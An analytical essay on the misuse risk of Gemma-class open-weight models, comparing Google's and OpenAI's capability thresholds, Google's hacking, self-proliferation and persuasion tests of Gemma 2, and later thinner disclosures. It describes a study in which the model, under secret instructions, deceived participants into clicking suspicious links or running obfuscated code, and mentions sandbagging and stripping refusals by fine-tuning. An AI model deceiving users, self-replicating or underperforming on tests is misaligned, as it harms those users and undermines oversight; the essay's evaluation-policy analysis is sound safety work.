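# Are Gemma-class open-weight AI models dangerous? Capability tests, the gap to closed models, and how many would fail

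## Open-weight models, the Gemma family and what a failed safety test means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Google's Gemma family and the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through a service where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let companies keep their data in-house, but they are also available to people who intend harm.

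The safety worry is about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. People who argue about this often have different models in mind. The leading open models of 2026 have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and trail the best closed models by months. The largest Gemma model has 31 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card. What a trillion-parameter model can do is therefore poor evidence of what Gemma can do, and vice versa.

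### What downloading the weights allows

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that combines them with an input text to produce the next word. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Finding their values, which is called training, is the expensive part. Google used 10,240 of its own AI chips to pre-train the largest Gemma 4 model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Somebody who downloads the finished weights doesn't have to pay for this training.

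People who have the file on their own machine can run the model offline, without anyone seeing what they ask. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning and costs far less than training a model from scratch, and then publish the altered version. They usually cannot rebuild the original model, because developers tend to keep the training data, and often the training code, private. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues think "open source" overstates how open most of these releases are. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, since the weights are enough to run the model and repurpose it.

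A release is also permanent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer of a closed model can still update its safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut it down after launch. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can do none of this. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's open models, which were allegedly used in Chinese military work that Meta's licence prohibited.

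Developers accept the technical point. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, a release of weights may let people remove any safeguard that Google trained into a model or deployed with it. (A safeguard is anything that stops a model's abilities from being misused, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or bans.)

Because published weights can't be recalled, a safety test also has to account for later improvements in the tools used with them. The developer of a closed model can retest its product every month. Weights published today will still be in circulation when better agent software and fine-tuning methods arrive, and people using them then will probably get more out of them than the original testers did.

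### The Gemma family

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the first two generations of Gemma in 2024, then Gemma 3 and the smaller Gemma 3n in 2025. Gemma 4 followed in 2026 in five sizes, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including for profit. Who can run a model depends largely on how much memory it needs, so the table gives the memory that the weights take up for text use, both as originally trained and in Google DeepMind's compressed versions. These store each weight in about four bits, or fewer for phones, instead of sixteen.

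| Gemma 4 model (2026, Apache 2.0) | Parameters | Memory, uncompressed | Memory, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion effective, 5.1 billion in total | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| E4B | 4.5 billion effective, 8 billion in total | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 12B | 12 billion | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB |
| 26B-A4B | 25.2 billion, of which 3.8 billion work at a time | 52.0 GB | 16.2 GB |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB |

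A long conversation adds about a gigabyte of memory for the 31B model, so the compressed version fits within the 24 gigabytes of a high-end gaming card. The two smallest models run on phones.

"Gemma-class" here means any open-weight model of up to about 40 billion parameters that runs on one graphics card, including Qwen models of similar size. The leading open models are much larger. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, Kimi K2.6 has a trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about a terabyte of memory even if it were compressed as much as Gemma 4 31B. Plenty of companies, universities and criminal groups could rent hardware like that, but a curious teenager wouldn't have it at home.

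A model's size matters less in ordinary conversation than one might expect. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026. GLM 5.1, with 24 times as many parameters, had 1475, and the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. The 24-point gap between Gemma and GLM means that voters would prefer GLM's answer about 53% of the time. However, these votes are a poor guide to whether a model can break into a server.

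Gemma-class models are also improving quickly. Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, which came out the year before and has about ten times as many parameters. A finding that "Gemma-class models cannot do X" should therefore include a date.

### Ability, refusal and harm

Many claims that a model is unsafe rest on a test in which it answered a request it should have declined. Such a test measures whether the model refuses, but not whether its answers are any good. A model that gives a wrong recipe for a nerve agent fails the test, even though the recipe would be of little use in making a weapon.

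Gemma 4 31B is a capable model that refuses well, at least by its developer's account. It scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Google DeepMind reports minimal violations of its content policies in tests without any external filter. Google publishes each Gemma 4 model both before and after the tuning that turns it into an assistant. The smallest model, E2B, is the opposite case in its raw, untuned form. It has only learnt to continue text and has not been taught to decline requests, but it also has little capability to misuse. Even after tuning, E2B scores 43.4% on the same science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It completes 3% of Terminal Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, against 36% for the 31B model.

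A test of refusals would pass the 31B model and fail the raw E2B. But with open weights the 31B is the greater concern, because a determined user can train away a model's refusals more easily than they can train in new abilities. OpenAI accounts for this in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to Google's policy. It measures dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and its testers are also meant to try fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

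Actual harm requires more than a capable model with no refusals. Someone who intends harm must also get the materials or network access, make the plan work and avoid arrest long enough to finish. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking that as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable because nobody monitors a downloaded model, so the public record of misuse is bound to be incomplete.

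### Capability thresholds in the developers' own words

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires extra protection. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete such a path. The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google's policy, dated April 17, 2026.

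Biology falls under a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if, in Google's reference scenarios, it gives people with limited or moderate resources enough uplift to increase the severe harm that Google would expect. Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person, measured, according to a footnote, against a world without generative AI. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

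OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". That includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Critical is a much higher bar, which in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

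OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model does, so an outsider with a practice network can at least try to check it. Google's threshold depends on how much extra harm is expected, which can't be estimated without assumptions about attackers and defenders. Google's framework doesn't describe its reference scenarios or give a figure for "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

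*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High cyber threshold as vague and argues that AI might enormously strengthen human hackers well before it automates anything. It also treats misuse as relatively low-stakes for models behind a company's service, since the company can withdraw a model once people are clearly misusing it, but that reasoning does not apply to open-weight models.

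The text may also change soon. OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

### Ruling danger out and proving it

Evaluators can't test most of these thresholds directly, because no one will let volunteers make a pathogen to find out whether a chatbot helped. They use stand-ins instead, such as questions about laboratory protocols or hacking puzzles of graded difficulty, and a low score on these is more conclusive than a high one. Suppose that making a certain pathogen requires, among other things, working out why a culture failed. A model that can't help with failed cultures can't give a novice the help that the threshold describes, so a low score nearly rules out that the model meets it. A high score doesn't show whether the novice could get the materials,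 do the manual work or produce enough of the pathogen.

OpenAI runs automated tests with thresholds it chose beforehand. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's safety group may conclude that the model is not High and stop there. If a model exceeds them, the group can recommend safeguards or what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may mean a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

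However, a weak score only rules out danger if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it involves prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. It also accounts for the possibility of sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Google handles the uncertainty by setting alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, which gives an early warning. That margin should be wider for open weights, since attackers can keep working on the same file for years.

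A test that finds no dangerous capability is more believable for a small model than for a leading one, and this is the main reason to treat them separately. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, seems to contradict this. He told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He is right about demonstrations, since a model's failure to break into a well-defended network on its own shows only that this attempt failed. He is also right about a model near a threshold, because slightly better elicitation might carry it over. His point is less convincing for a two-billion-parameter model that scores not far above chance on skills an attack would require.

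Safety tests can no longer always rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Zhang recounts that Anthropic said of its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026 that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. That statement was about the limits of the tests, but after more testing OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Anyone estimating a base rate, the share of some stated group of open models that would fail a stated test, has to decide whether to count "we could not rule it out" as a failure, which would raise the share.

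### Three standards for failing

Even with perfect tests, people would disagree about which models fail, because they apply different standards.

Under an absolute standard, a model fails if its abilities reach a capability threshold. The core of the Google and OpenAI policies works this way. Their thresholds compare a model with a fixed point in the past, so the spread of other AI models does not change them. The drawback is that a model can fail even when blocking it would protect hardly anybody, because an equally able model is already on thousands of hard drives.

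A marginal standard answers that objection. Under this standard, a model fails only if it adds materially to what people can already do with available tools and models. Both companies can use a version of it. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High model without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

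Under a further exception in Google's text, the company could publish the weights of a Gemma model that reached a Critical Capability Level. Google normally has to protect such a model's weights against theft to a recommended standard, but it may waive that standard if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It would still have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

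Marginal reasoning can allow a large increase in capability through a series of small ones. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little, but the tenth may still be far more capable than anything that existed at the start. Zhang raises the more practical problem that the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often hard to get.

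Under a process standard, a model fails if its developer has not run and published adequate safety tests, regardless of what the model can do. Lawmakers tend to favor this approach. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage risks, and the EU's AI Act imposes documentation requirements, though neither prescribes particular technical protections against weapons or hacking misuse. Özcan and colleagues argue partly on this basis when they criticize Meta for releasing its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. An advantage of this standard is that outsiders can check compliance by reading what a developer has published. But it does not measure danger, since a careful developer can thoroughly document a hazardous model.

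A model can easily pass one standard and fail another. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a two-billion-parameter model to write recipes and uploads it with no documentation, it passes the absolute and marginal standards but fails the process standard. A trillion-parameter model that gives novices real help with a known pathogen fails the absolute standard, but it passes the other two if it is published with a full safety report a month after a rival released an equally able model. If the same model came out a month before the rival's, it would fail the marginal standard too.

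### How far developers' criteria differ

Developers do not agree on what the absolute standard requires either. The best evidence is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It splits the question "does this model provide uplift?" into separate criteria covering who the user is, which weapons and attack stages count, and how much the model must improve the user's performance. It then compares those criteria with the policies of five developers and with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

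Companies measure uplift from different baselines. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Meta with textbooks, the internet and existing AI. By Meta's measure, each new chatbot on the market makes it harder for the next one to count as dangerous. Only Amazon asks whether a model would let people "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon; Gupta and colleagues found no such condition in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

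Developers' assumptions about the attacker vary just as much. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve developers' policies. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a person with only introductory biology experience. For cyberattacks, the American start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe a specific attacker.

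Gupta and colleagues also ran a large trial whose results show why the choice of criteria matters. They asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some had only a search engine and some also had an unreleased frontier model. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved some rating by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. They also compared the experts' estimates of success with how often real plots had got that far.

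| Type of weapon | Rated expert-level instruction or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Rate in past plots | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The researchers set the bar for expert-level instruction at 10%, so the model would fail in all four areas on that criterion alone, but on material uplift it fails in only one. In the chemical area, it gave expert-quality instruction in more than two thirds of cases but did not materially improve the plans. A model can therefore score well on a test of knowledge and add very little danger. These are ratings of plans on paper, and nobody carried one out.

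Under their own rules, OpenAI and Google could reasonably classify this model differently based on the same trial. OpenAI no longer sets thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, so the one area where the trial found material uplift would not make the model High. Google's CBRN threshold does cover radiological weapons, but the trial's scenarios involved attacks meant to cause a hundred or more casualties, and Google would have to decide whether that is "severe" or belongs to its lower, tracked level.

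Amazon added training data aimed at the weak spot and updated its content moderation system, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If the weights had been open, users would have downloaded the effects of the training but not the moderation system, and they can undo training. Open-weight developers most need an answer to this problem, but Zhang found that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which attackers they plan for. An outsider who wants to apply an absolute standard to many open models therefore has to use another company's.

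## What Google's own tests of Gemma found

When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it wrote in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that it had held them to a higher bar than its proprietary models because fewer safeguards exist for open ones. It listed tests of CBRN risks, cybersecurity and autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other machines and keep running. Gemma has become far more capable since then, but Google now publishes much less about what malicious users could do with the models.

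### Gemma 2: hacking and self-copying

The most detailed results are for Gemma 2 27B, the largest model of its 2024 generation. In *Gemma 2*, Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues (2024) gave it tests that Google DeepMind had also used on its closed Gemini models. The model is long out of date, but no later Gemma has a comparable set of published scores.

Google tested Gemma's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. The three sets of challenges were InterCode-CTF, which is the easiest; Google's internal suite; and a set based on Hack the Box, a site where people practise hacking.

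Google also tested self-proliferation, its term for autonomous replication. The ten scenarios included setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. The researchers counted how many scenarios the model finished alone, then tested it separately on 45 intermediate steps. They also measured how much information, in bits, an expert would have to supply for the model to finish everything. A lower number means the model is closer to managing without help.

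| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's internal hacking suite | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation, whole scenarios | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation, single steps | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Expert help needed, in bits | 12,462 | 13,026 | 11,046 |

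Gemma 2 could do beginner-level hacking but almost nothing harder. It solved 34 challenges on InterCode-CTF, nearly three times the 12 solved by CodeGemma 7B, an earlier and smaller Google coding model. It also solved six more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, though that difference could easily be chance. Google left out the challenges that need internet access, for security reasons, so these scores aren't directly comparable with other laboratories' scores.

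The test sets are small, so the zero scores don't rule out some hacking ability. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each Hack the Box challenge would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Riviere and colleagues also tested the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and they describe no attempt to fine-tune it for hacking or remove its refusals first. Because the weights are open, an attacker would probably try at least one of these.

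In the self-proliferation tests, Gemma 2 completed about half of the individual steps but finished none of the scenarios, not even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. In one scenario it completed every step when tested on each separately, but could not do them all in sequence. With a person stepping in whenever it got stuck, the model would therefore have got further than it did alone.

Google also used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model could spot security flaws in code. Gemma 2 scored 63%, 57% and 53% on three datasets, which Google considers close to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored about the same, with 60%, 58% and 56%. Because both models did little better than guessing, the test is a poor measure of the difference between them.

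### Gemma 2: persuasion and weapons knowledge

Google also ran persuasion studies with people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. In one, 100 people role-played with the model as friends catching up after a long time. Afterwards, 80% felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, compared with 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 75% wanted to speak to Gemma 2 again, a higher share than for any of the Gemini models.

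A second study tested deception. Participants believed a chatbot would help them learn new things, but the model had secret instructions to get them to do something else. Gemma 2 persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run obfuscated code in their browser. Google partly attributes these results to the trust people place in a study, so a stranger on the internet would presumably persuade fewer people.

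The other two studies found that Gemma 2 had little ability to persuade. People who had received a £20 bonus gave no more of it to charity after talking to Gemma 2 than people whom the researchers simply asked to donate. In short conversations about factual questions, human persuaders shifted participants' beliefs towards the wrong answer by 23% on average, while Gemma 2 had almost no effect. It was much better at arguing for the right answer, shifting beliefs by 18%, compared with 20% for the humans.

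Gemma 2 was about as persuasive as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, although it solved just over half as many of the easier hacking challenges. The gap between a small model and a large one can therefore differ from one dangerous ability to another.

The weapons test was the least informative part. Google used an internal set of multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a similar test of chemical hazards that outside chemists had developed. It rated the model's knowledge as "low" but gave no scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the next rating up, or what that rating would be.

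### Gemma 3: a shorter list

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, contains no hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion results. Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible and therefore requires rigorous risk assessment. It said it had prioritised a "streamlined" set of tests to balance development speed with targeted safety testing, and was reserving in-depth assessments for models that might present a heightened risk.

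Google kept two kinds of test for Gemma 3. The first measured how often the model broke content policies in response to adversarial requests, as judged by human raters. Google described the violation rate as low. The second was the multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge, which Google ran because Gemma 3 had become better at science and mathematics. Google again rated the model's knowledge as "low" without giving a score.

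Google's reason for the weapons test is a good one, but it also applies to hacking. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose from 34.3% to 42.4%. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 20.4% to 29.7%. The gain in programming was slightly larger than the gain in science, so a new hacking test would seem justified too.

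Such a test might well have shown Gemma 3 solving many more InterCode challenges than the 34 Gemma 2 solved. Google described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved 62 of the 76 challenges. But the comparison is loose, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was well ahead on GPQA Diamond, with 59.1%, and nobody can tell from what Google published how many challenges Gemma 3 would have solved.

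### Gemma 4: much more capable, with no published hacking or weapons score

The increase in ability from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was much larger, as the scores that Google DeepMind published in July 2026 show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming problems | 29.1% | 80.0% |
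| Codeforces | Programming contests, scored as a rating | 110 | 2150 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Difficult command-line tasks | 4% | 36% |
| Tau2, telecom | Solving a customer's problem with software tools | 3.1% | 69.3% |
| MRCR v2 | Finding the right passages in a very long text | 13.5% | 66.4% |

Some of this gain comes from a new "thinking" mode, in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google DeepMind labels the Gemma 3 column "no think" in the model card, the summary that accompanies the download, so the comparison exaggerates how much the underlying network improved. This hardly matters for misuse, because everyone who downloads Gemma 4 gets the thinking mode.

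None of these benchmarks measures hacking or weapons work, but Gemma 4 improved at writing code, running commands, using tools and keeping track of long outputs, all of which are needed to attack a network. It also doubled Gemma 3's score on graduate-level science, so it would probably do at least somewhat better on multiple-choice questions about pathogens. That makes it hard to assume that Gemma 3's "low" rating for weapons knowledge still applies.

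The gains extend to a model small enough for laptops. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, June 2026) reports that it scores 78.8% on GPQA Diamond and 72% on LiveCodeBench. Both scores are far above those of Gemma 3 27B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

Google's published safety results for Gemma 4 cover only whether the models would produce child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech or harassment. Google reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals, but gives no rates. Neither the technical report nor the model card's safety results include scores for hacking, weapons knowledge, self-proliferation or persuasion. Researchers also compared refusals across the Gemma generations in 2026, but refusals don't show what a model can do.

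Google says that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as its Gemini models. Taken literally, that would include the hacking and weapons tests that Google runs on Gemini, which would mean Google has the results and hasn't published them. It could also mean only the content tests. Google adds that it upheld the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, but it runs that policy's tests on models it considers frontier, and a 31-billion-parameter model may not count. The company has gone from claiming a higher bar for Gemma in 2024 to claiming the same bar in 2026. Its product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, refers only to infrastructure security, which has little to do with misuse.

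In December 2026, Google released two specialised models built on Gemma 4. CellGemma predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to Razzaq's *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (2026). MedGemma 2, released days later, is a medical model that can search patient records and write code for clinical calculations. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that it beats Gemma 4 on several tests of clinical tool use, and that people have made more than 1,000 specialised derivatives of the MedGemma family. Tests of Gemma 4 on its release day can't cover abilities that Google or anyone else trains into it later.

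### Does testing Gemini cover Gemma?

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* explains why Google tested that model less. Google's heuristic is that carefully testing a stronger model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. If Gemini can't help a novice make a weapon, and Gemma is worse than Gemini at everything that matters for making one, then Gemma can't help either. Google doesn't repeat the heuristic in the Gemma 4 report, but it is still the best available argument that Gemma 4 is below Google's thresholds.

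How reassuring this is depends on what Google found in Gemini. Google says it built Gemma 4 from Gemini 3 research, so the natural comparison is Gemini 3 Pro, which is presumably the stronger model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels.

The evidence on weapons is fairly broad. Google used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had experts work through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to get help that the internet doesn't already offer. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate, but they contained little that was new and lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need. Outside testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to people with less, and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered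 early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used an older Gemini model.

On hacking, Gemini 3 Pro came closer to Google's critical level. Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and estimated with experts what each step had cost the attackers, to see how much AI could reduce that cost. It then gave the model challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 older challenges and none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. That put it above Google's alert threshold but below the critical level. Its successor also fell between the two, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived copy of Google's document with commentary.

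The inference from Gemini to Gemma is therefore stronger for weapons than for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for weapons, which leaves some room for error. For hacking, Google could say only that the model was above the alert threshold and below the critical one, and that it would keep using safeguards to reduce the risk. Those safeguards don't come with a downloaded Gemma. If Gemma 4 31B is about as good at hacking as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also crossed the alert threshold, then Google has published the weights of a model that would trigger an alert if it were closed. Outsiders can't check this, because Google has published no hacking score for Gemma 4. It has also retired the other hacking tests used in its earlier model cards, saying they add little to the new ones.

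Even the weapons result deserves some caution. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, Google revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. That change may be justified, but it is part of the reason Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold despite scoring higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions.

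The heuristic also works only if the models rank in the same order on every dangerous ability, and Google's 2024 results show that they may not. In the deception study, Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43% of participants to click the suspicious link, while the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra persuaded only 18% and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro 36%. Chance may explain part of this, and abilities such as advanced hacking probably follow general capability more closely than persuasion does. Still, quickly testing the weaker model on each ability would cost Google little compared with training it.

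Fine-tuning is the more serious problem for an open-weight model. Google tests Gemini in roughly the form that people will use, but anyone can keep training Gemma on data of their choice, as Google did for medicine. The result for Gemini applies to a Gemma model fine-tuned for hacking only if the extra training doesn't make it better at hacking than Gemini. That is a reasonable assumption when the gap between the two models is large. Gemma 3 was far behind Gemini 2.0 Pro in science, scoring 42.4% against 64.7% on GPQA Diamond, so Google's reasoning was more convincing then. Google could strengthen the argument now by fine-tuning Gemma 4 for the dangerous task and comparing it with Gemini.

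The heuristic gives no assurance when the stronger model's own safety is in doubt, as it was with Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* that Google introduced the model on September 30, 2026, and at first restricted it to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary of its assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Weaker models may still be safe when a stronger one isn't, but someone has to test them to find out.

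Google's approach to making Argon safe relies on controlling access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards that operate while the model is running, monitoring and action against accounts after launch, and trusted access. None of these measures would work for published weights. If Google builds the next Gemma on Gemini 4 research, it will have to base its assurance that the model is safe on tests of an older model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, or on tests of Gemma itself. It can only rely on the older model if the new Gemma is still clearly weaker.

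### The "negligible effect" argument

Google's other defence of Gemma was that larger, powerful open models were already available. In both the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports, it argued that releasing the model would therefore have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape". This argument is the simplest form of the marginal standard and doesn't depend on what Gemma can do. Google does not repeat the statement for Gemma 4 and does not explain why.

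The premise was sounder for Gemma 2 than for Gemma 3. In 2024, Google wrote of "larger and more powerful" open models, and four of them ranked above Gemma 2 27B in Arena's votes. In 2025, it wrote only of "larger powerful" ones. By then only one open model, DeepSeek-R1, ranked above Gemma 3 27B, and Google was advertising that Gemma had overtaken models many times its size. It is hard to promote a model as better than its larger rivals while arguing that those rivals make it irrelevant, although votes on chat answers are weak evidence of dangerous abilities. The premise had become sounder again when Google dropped it, with seven entries for larger open models ranked above Gemma 4 31B in June 2026.

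Someone with only a single graphics card can't easily run a much larger open model, so for that person Gemma should be compared with other models that fit on one card. On Google's own chart from April 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 and Qwen 3.5 27B had 1404. That gap means voters would prefer Gemma's answer about 57% of the time, which is a modest improvement. Gemma adds even less for well-funded criminals, who can rent machines that run larger models.

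Another weakness of the argument, common to all uses of the marginal standard, is that each release can justify the next. Google cited other companies' open models in 2024 and 2025. Those companies can now cite Gemma 4 when they release similarly capable models, and Google can cite those models when it releases Gemma 5. If a company released one of the earlier models without adequate tests, later developers are relying on a safety judgement that no one made.

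Google is right that withholding Gemma would make the world very little safer, since people could still download the larger open models, and it would take away a useful tool. A developer that releases the most capable open model to date can't make the same argument, because no stronger open model is available and its release increases what everyone can do with open models. On this view, the leading open models need more scrutiny than the small models that follow them.

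I find no fault with that as far as it goes, but it leaves Google with something to prove.

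## How far open models trail closed ones on general benchmarks

Google argues for releasing Gemma on the grounds that it is weaker than Gemini and that stronger open models are already available. Researchers usually check such comparisons with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also use benchmarks to estimate the lag of open models, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it.

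The lag matters for safety because it is a rough measure of warning time, the period between a closed model proving good at something dangerous and anyone being able to download a model that is equally good. Estimates from 2026 put the leading open models two to ten months behind. Some estimates for the same model differ by this much, so a good part of the range must come from the tests.

### How many benchmarks become one score

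An average of percentages is a poor summary of a model's ability because models have often taken different tests, and going from 90% to 95% on an easy test isn't the same achievement as going from 40% to 45% on a hard one. Educational testers developed item response theory to deal with the same problem when students sit different exams.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, uses a simple version. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

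p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A model doesn't need results on every test, because other models' results show how hard the missing tests are.

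CAISI reports abilities on a stretched scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and gave it 800 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. What that means in percentages depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | DeepSeek's odds | GPT-5.5's odds (14 times higher) | GPT-5.5's chance |
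|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

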